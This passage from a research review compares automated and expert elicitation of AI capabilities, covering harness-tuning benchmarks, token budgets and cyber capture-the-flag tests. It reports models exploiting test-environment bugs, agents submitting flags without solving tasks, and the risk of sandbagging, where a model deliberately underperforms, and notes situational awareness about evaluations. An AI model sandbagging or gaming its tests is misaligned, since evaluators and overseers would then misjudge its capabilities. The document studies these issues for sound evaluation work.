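# Automated and expert elicitation of AI capabilities compared across biology, cyber and AI research

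## What automated and expert elicitation are, and how to measure the gap between them

Capability elicitation is the use of prompting, tool-building, extra computing or fine-tuning (a further round of training on examples of the task) to find out what an AI model can do at its best. A model's score on a test depends on its instructions, whether it can run code or search the web, how long it may work, and whether testers have noticed recurring formatting errors in its answers. Human specialists can do elicitation, and software and other AI models can now do some of it too, but the two approaches can produce different estimates of the same model's capabilities.

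A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to elicit it. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cyber-security tests, by up to twenty times, mainly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites this case as a reason to take elicitation seriously. Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

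A low score can falsely reassure people assessing a model's risk if the tester made little effort, because people who want to misuse the model may try harder. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for makers of general-purpose AI, reflects this concern by defining elicitation as work that makes it possible to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of likely misusers.

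The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that elicitation has no clear stopping point because some further improvement is always possible. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Nobody can measure how far a score falls below the model's true maximum, so the gap discussed here is the difference between the scores from two elicitation efforts, which can be measured.

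### What an expert team does

In expert elicitation, human specialists design, steer or repeatedly improve the test of a given model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how that institute does this. The team starts by setting a baseline (the model's score with a plain set-up), choosing the type of analysis and trying everything out in a pilot study. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on AISI's protocol and suggests using a handful of tasks in the pilot, perhaps two to five.

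Then somebody reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, and repairs the egregious failures. Deciding which failures deserve repair is harder than it sounds. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models, sorts them into three types:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability. A bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it hands in an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent. (The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write before the tester stops the run.)
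- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that works here and may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but one told to hurry will make mistakes on other tasks.

METR recommends fixing spurious failures whenever they appear, even in the final test, and leaving real failures uncorrected if they persist after honest attempts to fix them on practice tasks. Tradeoffs may be treated either way, as long as the team is consistent. METR had not tested whether failures fall into these types, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

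Testers spend the most time on the harness, or scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model act as an agent. AISI's testers may give the model a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or set several copies to criticise one another's output. They also match their effort to the attacker they have in mind, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

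A team that adjusts a prompt until it solves twenty particular tasks learns little about how well the prompt would work on other tasks. Under the International Network's guidance, testers therefore tune on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from a separate 20–30% that they have not looked at. The guidance lists tuning on the reported tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

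Under METR's proposal, testers have not finished elicitation if they believe another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the whole process within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures by hand might take a lot of labour. Automation is attractive mainly because it could reduce this labour.

### What software and testing agents do instead

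In automated elicitation, software or AI agents run the process and no human steers the model during the test. The simplest version is a fixed pipeline. A program gives the model each task in a standard harness, stops it when the token budget runs out, and passes the answer to a scorer, without anyone investigating why the model failed a task.

A testing agent takes over part of the specialist's job. *Elicitation or Expansion* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines a set-up in which a coding agent reads earlier versions of the harness along with their scores and run records, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a revision. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models do this kind of tuning. Other agents write the test itself. The one in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) produces the grading criteria, the test code and a report, and 65% of its evaluations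 ran and gave substantive results at the first attempt. Having to retry the rest is tolerable when the failure is an obvious crash, but less so when a broken test returns a low score with no sign of an error.

An evaluation can use automated *scoring* without automated elicitation. In a capture-the-flag task, a type of security exercise, finding a hidden string proves that a system was broken into. The string is fixed, so a program can check it. AISI (2024) used ten such tasks that experts had written privately, and a program graded them. The elicitation was still expert work, because AISI built a special harness with dedicated hacking software for the harder exercises.

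Human and machine labour also overlap in practice. People write the pipelines, and models help maintain them. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the infrastructure for those models' own evaluations. The useful way to distinguish automated from expert elicitation is by who diagnoses and improves the performance of the model being tested.

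### The gap, with a worked example

The automated-expert gap is a model's score under expert elicitation minus the same model's score under automated elicitation on the same tasks:

*G* = *S*(expert) − *S*(automated)

*G* is positive when specialists elicit something that automated elicitation missed, and negative when the reverse happens. A negative *G* is quite possible, since an agent can try hundreds of variations overnight.

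Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers give one model 50 security tasks. It solves 30 after specialists have worked on the harness, and 22 after an AI agent has done the tuning. Security professionals working unaided solve 35. This expert score is the human baseline, which testers compare with the model's score. An uplift study compares people who have access to the model with similar people who do not. Here, novices solve an average of 5 tasks without the model and 17.5 with it.

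| Comparison | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-run test against agent-run test | 60% against 44% | +16 points |
| Model in the expert-run test against human baseline | 60% against 70% | −10 points |
| Novices with the model against novices without | 35% against 10% | +25 points |

Only the top row measures the gap, and it suggests that the agent-run test understated the model's capability. The middle row suggests that the model is still short of professional standard, and the bottom row that it more than triples what a beginner can do. All three conclusions are correct, but they give different impressions of how capable the model is. If a better testing agent got the model to 62%, the gap would become −2 points and the other two rows would not change.

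The 16-point gap in the example could be due to chance. If each side has 50 tasks and the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +35 points. Using the same tasks on both sides usually narrows the interval, but small test sets still cannot reliably detect small gaps.

### What makes the comparison fair

Subtracting one score from the other is meaningful only if the automated and expert efforts use the same model, tasks, token budget and scoring rule. Under the International Network's guidance, how answers are evaluated should always be comparable, but how they are generated may vary if the aim is to find a model's best performance. A gap study follows this pattern in that each side chooses its own prompts and tools while everything else stays fixed.

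A fair comparison of automated and expert elicitation requires the same model with the same settings and safeguards. Two providers can serve one model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and a version with its safeguards switched off will outscore one that refuses half the questions. The tasks must also be ones that neither the automated method nor the experts used for tuning.

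Token budgets need equal care, because a larger budget alone can raise scores, notably in cyber security. The budget leaves out the specialists' hours and any resources the testing agent used while tuning. A study should report these along with the token budget, so that readers can tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from more resources.

Scoring causes the most trouble in measuring the gap. Evaluators have to choose how many attempts to allow and how to treat cheating. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 reflects how reliably a model succeeds, while pass@64 reflects how many tasks it can solve given many tries. Kim and colleagues found that a harness can score higher than another at pass@1 but lower at pass@64. Cheating affected the results when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment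 more often than any public model METR had run on the same simple harness. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave about 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If the expert team used one of these rules and the automated pipeline another, the difference in scoring would be much larger than any real effect of elicitation.

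### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure elicitation. It studied post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent, and what outsiders could add afterwards. METR used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and estimation problems, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. In the same basic harness, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. METR reported this gain as 26 percentage points, a difference due to rounding, and it was comparable to the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

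METR's specialists then worked on the June 2023 release. They added tools, rewrote prompts, and had the model generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among the eight. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

If the basic harness stands in for a fixed automated pipeline, those 8 points are a rough and weak early estimate of the gap. The estimate could be too high because METR kept some kinds of task only after seeing an agent succeed on them, and spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. But METR could also fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left many obvious techniques untried, which could make the estimate too low. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders would find it hard to dramatically improve a competently post-trained model.

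METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is about even, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The companies had designed both products for use with a person present, so GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help even though there was no user.

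*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects on a set of general-assistant questions. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst of three harnesses differed by 28 points on the harder questions when runs ruined by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. Part of the effect may come from the simplest harness having a different web tool from the other two. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results went against this. METR's reassuring result therefore may not hold for newer models or other kinds of task.

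### Whose behaviour the score is meant to bound

A risk assessor also has to know what a high or low score bounds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that use much the same techniques. One, human-bounding elicitation, estimates how much a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools for it or fine-tuning it. A red team plays the adversary, so the bound depends on whether the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the lone terrorists they represent, but they are not more capable than the whole machine-learning research community, so the bound can become outdated once a model's weights are public.

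The gap between automated and expert elicitation matters a great deal for this purpose, but the expert score is not necessarily the right one, because attackers can use tuning agents too. The prudent figure is the higher of the two scores.

Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns how dangerously a model might perform if something in real use unlocked behaviour that the test never showed. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In an example from Redwood, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five to draw out its best effort, and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks involves colluding with other AI systems and the model does badly, the developer still cannot rule collusion out, because the model may be sandbagging on that task alone. A gap of zero between expert and automated elicitation would not rule it out either,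 since both may have missed the same concealed ability. Redwood's author thought that models at the time were not yet capable of such targeted deception. That assumption is now harder to rely on, because METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Redwood Research points out that training a model to imitate human experts can hold it back if its best strategy differs from theirs. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Specialists who build a harness around their own working habits may hold a model back in the same way, which would help to explain negative gaps.

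### Four kinds of evidence

Few studies measure results under both automated and expert elicitation. Most of what researchers know about the gap in cyber security, biology and AI research comes from four study designs, and three of them measure something related to the gap instead of the gap itself.

Uplift studies are best suited to biology, where success in the lab depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. These studies measure how much a model helps real users compared with a status quo such as internet search. Because participants differ in how well they question the model, the studies cannot measure the gap between automated and expert elicitation. When a study finds no benefit, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or the participants may have failed to elicit it.

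Comparisons with a human baseline show how demanding the tasks are and whether a model has reached professional level, but not how the model would have scored with a different elicitation effort. The automated score does limit the possible gap, since expert elicitation can add at most 5 percentage points on tasks where a model already scores 95%.

Some experiments compare a standalone model, which does the task without human involvement, with people who use a model. These come closer to measuring the gap between automated and expert elicitation, since the person is steering the model. But the person also knows about the subject, so if the human-model pair does better, the study can't separate the effect of steering from that of knowledge unless it also measures the person alone. The opposite result is easier to interpret, because if people with the model do worse than the model by itself,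 their steering is lowering performance.

The direct evidence comes from experiments in which agents and specialists separately carry out elicitation on the same model, so *G* can be calculated directly from the scores. This design suits tasks that return a quick, reliable score for an agent to improve against, such as capture-the-flag tasks or a cyber range (a simulated computer network for safely rehearsing multi-step attacks). It is much harder to apply to a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, or to research judgement, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and see which results matter.

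## AI agents that tune another model's prompts and tools

In the most literal form of automated elicitation, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites and tests the harness around another model. Many such experiments appeared in 2026. They measure fairly well how far an agent can raise a model's score from a weak start, but few give specialists the same task, so most don't show how agents and specialists compare.

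A better harness can raise a model's score substantially. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al.) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in a deliberately simple harness. The best public harness known to use that model scored 62.2%. The paper treated the two figures as low- and high-elicitation estimates. If the simple harness represents a fixed pipeline and the public one represents expert work, the gap between the two approaches is about 29 points, though some of that probably came from extra computing and from prompts written for this benchmark.

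Starace cites these figures next to the 28-point spread between harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions. The GAIA results also show why the tuning has to be repeated for each model. On the harder questions, splitting the work between a planner, an actor and a rater clearly helped two of the three Claude models, and all three once Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero. A harness that wrote a plan and then carried it out gave Gemini its best score on the harder questions, 86%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% with it on the easier ones. Specialists who repeat this work for every release will soon run out of time, which is a practical reason to give it to an agent.

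### How HarnessOpt-Bench measures tuning

*HarnessOpt-Bench*, which Scale AI published in August 2026, tests every tuning agent under the same rules. The agent, called the optimizer, is a language model working through coding software such as Claude Code. It receives a seed harness, a small Python program that the benchmark's designers deliberately left untuned. The seed for OfficeQA, a set of questions about public documents, has about 130 lines, three tools and a generic prompt. The optimizer may rewrite the program but cannot change the model it calls, the task environment or the scorer.

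The designers divided the tasks into three sets:

- **Development (20%).** The optimizer sees each task, its result and the record of the run, so it can work out what went wrong.
- **Validation (40%).** It sees only the overall score, which it can use to choose between versions.
- **Test (40%).** It sees nothing. A separate server runs the final version on these tasks, three times each.

The optimizer can make up to four full passes through each of the development and validation sets, and the model being tuned has a token limit. The optimizer then nominates one version. Its own reasoning is not limited, so the results don't account for the compute that reasoning uses.

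Raw improvements are hard to compare across tasks, because a seed that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. The benchmark therefore divides the improvement by the room that was left. If scores run from 0 to 1, that room is 1 − *S*(seed), and the normalized gain is:

*g* = (*S*(final) − *S*(seed)) / (1 − *S*(seed))

A perfect final harness gives *g* = 1, no change gives 0, and a harness worse than the seed gives a negative number. On OfficeQA the seed scored 0.341, which left 0.659 to gain. Claude Opus 5, using the same coding software as the other optimizers, achieved *g* = 0.63, which raised the score by 0.63 × 0.659, or about 0.415, to about 0.76.

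| Task | Seed score | Gain with Opus 5 | Resolution band | Final score, from the gain | Best stock harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.34 | 0.63 | ±0.045 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of texts) | 0.46 | 0.48 | ±0.066 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a command line) | 0.24 | 0.29 | ±0.054 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | 0.00 | 0.47 | ±0.035 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

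The resolution band measures noise in the gain. The researchers scored the same harness twice on the same tasks and treated any difference smaller than the gap between the two scores as unresolved. GAIA's seed was a stub that could not run, so the GAIA row measures building an agent from scratch.

Opus 5 was the strongest of the five optimizers overall. GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench were indistinguishable from zero. Changing the optimizer model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.079 for changing the coding software it used. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. An automated score depends heavily on the optimizer model, so a comparison made with last year's optimizer may already overstate the gap between automated and expert elicitation.

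### Agents' harnesses against people's

*HarnessOpt-Bench* does not include a comparison with human experts tuning the harness. The last column of the table gives the best score among five open-source harnesses that people had built for general use, each used without changes. Opus 5's leads over this baseline on OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus are too small to distinguish from noise, and on Terminal-Bench it scored about 15 points lower. The baseline is also weak, because nobody had adapted the harnesses to the tasks. Specialists with the same seed and budget as Opus 5 might have beaten both Opus 5 and the baseline.

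Terminal-Bench offers a tougher comparison because teams of engineers compete on its public leaderboard. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code search for a better Terminal-Bench harness, giving it a folder of all earlier versions and their full run records. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses and took a few hours.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the resulting harness passed 76.4% of the 89 tasks. Terminus-KIRA, a harness that engineers had tuned by hand, passed 74.7%, so the gap (expert minus automated) is −1.7 points, or one or two tasks. The top human entry, ForgeCode, has a reported score of 81.8%, which would make the gap +5.4 points, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. Their search started from two human-built harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, so 76.4% is better read as the result of expert work plus automated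 refinement. They also searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, arguing that the benchmark was too small and expensive to split.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did split the benchmark. Its system diagnoses failures in small batches of tasks, patches the harness, and keeps the version that does best on separate development tasks. On 40 unseen test tasks, again with Opus 4.6, the tuned harness scored 50.0%, against 47.5% for the human-built Terminus-KIRA and 40.0% for the harness it started from. The lead over KIRA was 2.5 points, or one task in 40. This is about the closest this line of work comes to a fair comparison between agents and engineers. It should favour the engineers, because KIRA's makers could refine it on the whole benchmark. But the result rests on one tuning run, and Meta-Harness scored only 43.3% when Park's team ran it on the same split. The best agents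 seem to be roughly level with good engineers, within several points, at tuning harnesses for command-line work.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Results on tasks held out from tuning are mixed. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported gains on held-out tasks in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks. In this method, a model tunes its own harness without help from a stronger model. It groups its failed runs by cause, proposes several small edits, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on either the visible or the held-out tasks and lowers neither score.

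Many of the edits are simple. One instructed MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early, and another interrupted it after 50 tool messages. A third instructed Qwen3.5 not to repeat a failed command unchanged. In one run under the old harness, Qwen3.5 had deleted the file it was supposed to deliver. METR would class much of this as repairing spurious failures, the part of elicitation that requires specialists to read a lot but use little expertise.

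The gains vary widely. GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on held-out software repairs. The method checked the held-out tasks in every round and rejected any edit that lowered their score, so they were not a clean test, and some of the improvement came from this selection. The Terminal-Bench percentages also imply a held-out set of only 21 tasks. Because the experiment started with a bare harness and had no human competitor, it shows that models can fix their own obvious problems but provides little evidence about the gap between automated and expert elicitation.

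Stricter tests have found smaller gains or none. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

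Park's system gained 10 points on a similar benchmark, while Wang's gained nothing. This may be because the two teams used different tuning methods, starting harnesses and editions of the benchmark, and Wang's team allowed only five rounds. How patches are selected probably matters too. When Park and colleagues removed the development-set check and the step in which an agent reviews each patch's side effects, their score on GAIA2, a simulated smartphone benchmark, fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the untuned harness's 53.0%.

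Kim and colleagues traced one failure of this kind to a few lines of code. Their tuned text-classification harness selected its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. On LawBench, where a model predicts the criminal charges in a legal case, this rule selected a prompt that allowed several answers, which suited cases with several charges. It selected the same prompt for a set of banking enquiries that each had only one correct label. For an enquiry from a customer in the United States who needed a new card, the model gave two labels, one of them correct, and the scorer marked the answer wrong.

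### More reliable, or able to do more

Kim and colleagues also asked whether tuning the harness makes a model succeed more often on tasks it could already do sometimes, or lets it do tasks it could not do before. Telling these apart requires many attempts at each task.

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it solves that task at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all tasks. In an invented example with two tasks, one harness gives success rates of 90% and 0%, and another gives 30% and 10%. With one attempt, the first harness scores 45% and the other 20%. With 64 attempts, the first scores only 50% because it never solves the second task, while the other harness scores almost 100%.

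The result was similar on LawBench, where the researchers used the Meta-Harness method, with Opus 5 as the tuner, on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. With one attempt per task, the tuned small model scored 44%, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 28% in a plain harness. The larger model had taken the lead by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 attempts it was ahead by 60% to 56%. Tuning raised the small model's one-attempt score by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from tasks that the untuned version could already solve at least once in 64 attempts. The tuned version solved seven tasks that the untuned version had not, and failed four that the untuned version had solved.

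Overall averages can also hide weakness on the hardest tasks. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several encyclopedia articles, a tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat an untuned 32-billion one on average at one attempt. On the hard questions, it never beat the larger model at any number of attempts, and none of the 40 harnesses the tuner tried in one search put it ahead. Tuning again with more hard questions brought the small model almost level on hard questions at one attempt (59.3% against 59.5%), but at 128 attempts it still solved only 73% against the larger model's 78%. On AppWorld, tuning raised the share of hard tasks the model could solve from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model reached 92% without tuning when it reasoned for longer.

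Tuning brought more new successes in tasks where the agent could search for information. In LawBench, the model gets the case description and examples from a fixed labelled pool, and a harness can only select and present these better. In HotpotQA, the harness also controls what the model searches for. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the article on George Litto in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

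Kim and colleagues compared tuned models with larger models or ones that used more reasoning. The study included no human tuner, so none of these differences measures the gap between automated and expert elicitation, but they do affect how to measure it. An attacker who can try a hundred times and see immediately which attempt worked cares about pass@100. If a tuning agent is told to maximize pass@1, evaluators using its harness may underestimate what such an attacker could achieve.

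### The cost and noise of one trial

A programmer can usually check a code change in seconds by running a test suite, but checking a change to a harness means running an unpredictable agent on many tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* distinguishes between these two situations. If trials take little time and compute, an optimizer can try many versions and keep the best without understanding why it works, but if they are noisy and take a lot of both, it has to reason from the few results it has.

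Small improvements to a harness take many runs to detect. Suppose a harness succeeds half the time and an edit raises that by 5 points. If all runs are independent, the difference between two scores based on *n* runs each has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). For a 5-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, *n* must be about 770, so comparing the two versions takes about 1,540 runs. With ten-minute tasks and 50 running at once, that is about five hours. A 20-point improvement needs only about 50 runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number of runs needed, but small improvements still require many. *Scale and Selection* (2026), a study of robot agents, mainly varies the number of runs per round to test whether more runs yield a better harness.

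An optimizer with too few runs will often keep a version that scored well by luck. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, most nominated harnesses scored lower on the hidden test than the best validation score the optimizer had seen, and luck in selection is one likely reason. The typical optimizer used only 4% of its allowed evaluation requests but 82% of its allowed task runs, so task runs were the tighter limit.

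Unreliable scoring does at least as much damage. Wang and colleagues had agents tune harnesses without telling them which runs had succeeded. The average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Making five attempts and having the model choose one gave 72.3%. Even with correct scores, tuning raised the success rate by only 2 points, and using the same budget for repeated attempts did much better.

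Revising the harness did help in video games, where feedback arrives constantly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 for the same number of moves. The model wrote its own tools, including some that compared successive frames or kept track of routes. It adapted to each game separately, so this is evidence of fast learning from feedback more than of a reusable harness.

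*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) identifies diagnosis as the bottleneck and notes that tuning a whole harness allows far fewer search steps than tuning a single prompt. With fewer trials, the tuner depends more on good diagnosis. In Lee and colleagues' text-classification experiment, the median harness scored 50.0% when the tuner could read full run records and 34.9% when it got summaries. In the *HarnessOpt-Bench* runs, optimizers that spent more of their effort reading results tended to gain less, which seems to conflict with Lee's result. But that is only a correlation, and weaker optimizers may have read more. Lee's result is the better guide because the team changed only what the tuner could see.

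This suggests that agents will tune well where trials are cheap, quick and reliably scored, and that specialists will keep a larger advantage elsewhere. Capture-the-flag tasks fit this description best, although extra computing may raise scores on them without any tuning. Simulated attacks on whole networks take longer per trial. Biology questions with an answer key should suit agents better than laboratory procedures, which can fail for reasons that nobody recorded. In AI research, a training run gives a clear score at some cost, as it does for agents that retrain models, but research judgement cannot be scored quickly.

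None of these benchmarks tests biology or cyber attack, so this remains a prediction. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, but the scores above combine them with system administration and machine learning tasks. The prediction also assumes that scarce trials hurt specialists less than agents, because specialists can draw on earlier experiments and tacit knowledge. If scarce trials hurt both equally, the gap will stay small in the laboratory too, and both scores will fall well short of what the model can do.

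## Cyber: capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks come closest to the cheap, quick and reliably scored trials that automated testing requires. A typical task gives the agent a small program, an encrypted file or a website with a flaw. A successful attack reveals the flag, a hidden string that a scoring program checks.

The agent also gets feedback before it reaches the flag. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a correctly deciphered message is readable at once, and a successful attack on a database exposes records that were previously inaccessible. Testers can restart many of these tasks from the same state, so a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens. A real login page, by contrast, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords.

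The flag is an imperfect check because an agent can sometimes produce it without breaking in. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It still got nine right, though seven of those tasks were probably very easy. In another run, an agent used a web address from a different task and returned that other task's flag. The researchers suspected that the model had seen part of the test set in training.

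### AISI's experiments with token budgets

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely helped much on cyber tasks because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of acting and reading the result.

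About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500, which is probably less than a specialist's pay for a month.

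AISI then extended the work beyond cyber security. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. It also included earlier AISI results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. Every model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions.

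The researchers kept the harness simple but raised the token caps, let the model replace older parts of its record with a summary when the record grew too long, and allowed up to 999 answers. In all cyber runs, the model was told whether it had succeeded. In half of the runs on the five non-cyber sets, it was told after each submission whether its answer was right (or, in medicine, its score). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

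| Test | Tasks | Usual token budget | Cap in the study | Average gain from usual budget to cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
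| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points on its own scale |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given; all ten models still improving at the cap |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | 1, with 32 steps | not given | 100 million | not given; three of five models still improving at the cap |

The gains on the two software sets are small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range, which was already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports a rise of about 25% on those two sets between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An automated pipeline with a 1-million-token limit would therefore substantially underestimate performance on software tasks too.

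### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, as METR does, but usually at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

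In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and this stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. All these figures use the 2.5-million-token limit, which AISI kept so that it could compare models over time, although it knew the limit understated their capabilities.

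When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

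The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier written that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million limit, because the models succeeded at almost everything. It is safer to read the figure as meaning that the horizon is about as long as these tasks can measure, or longer.

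Longer tasks suffer most from a tight budget because they need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and recorded the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The relationship with human working time was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

An hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task if *b* is 1, and about 18 times as many if *b* is 0.7. AISI also gives a rougher estimate that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. These figures grow faster than either exponent implies, so only the general direction, that longer tasks need more tokens, is dependable.

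The same formula can be used to check the horizon result. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a 20-fold increase, should let models complete tasks 20 times as long if *b* is 1, and about 70 times as long if *b* is 0.7. The frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. The comparison is loose, since the formula describes the success that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate. The shortage of long tasks in the suite may also have held the estimate down. Still, the result suggests that tokens were not the only limit on the models.

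### The plateau on HealthBench

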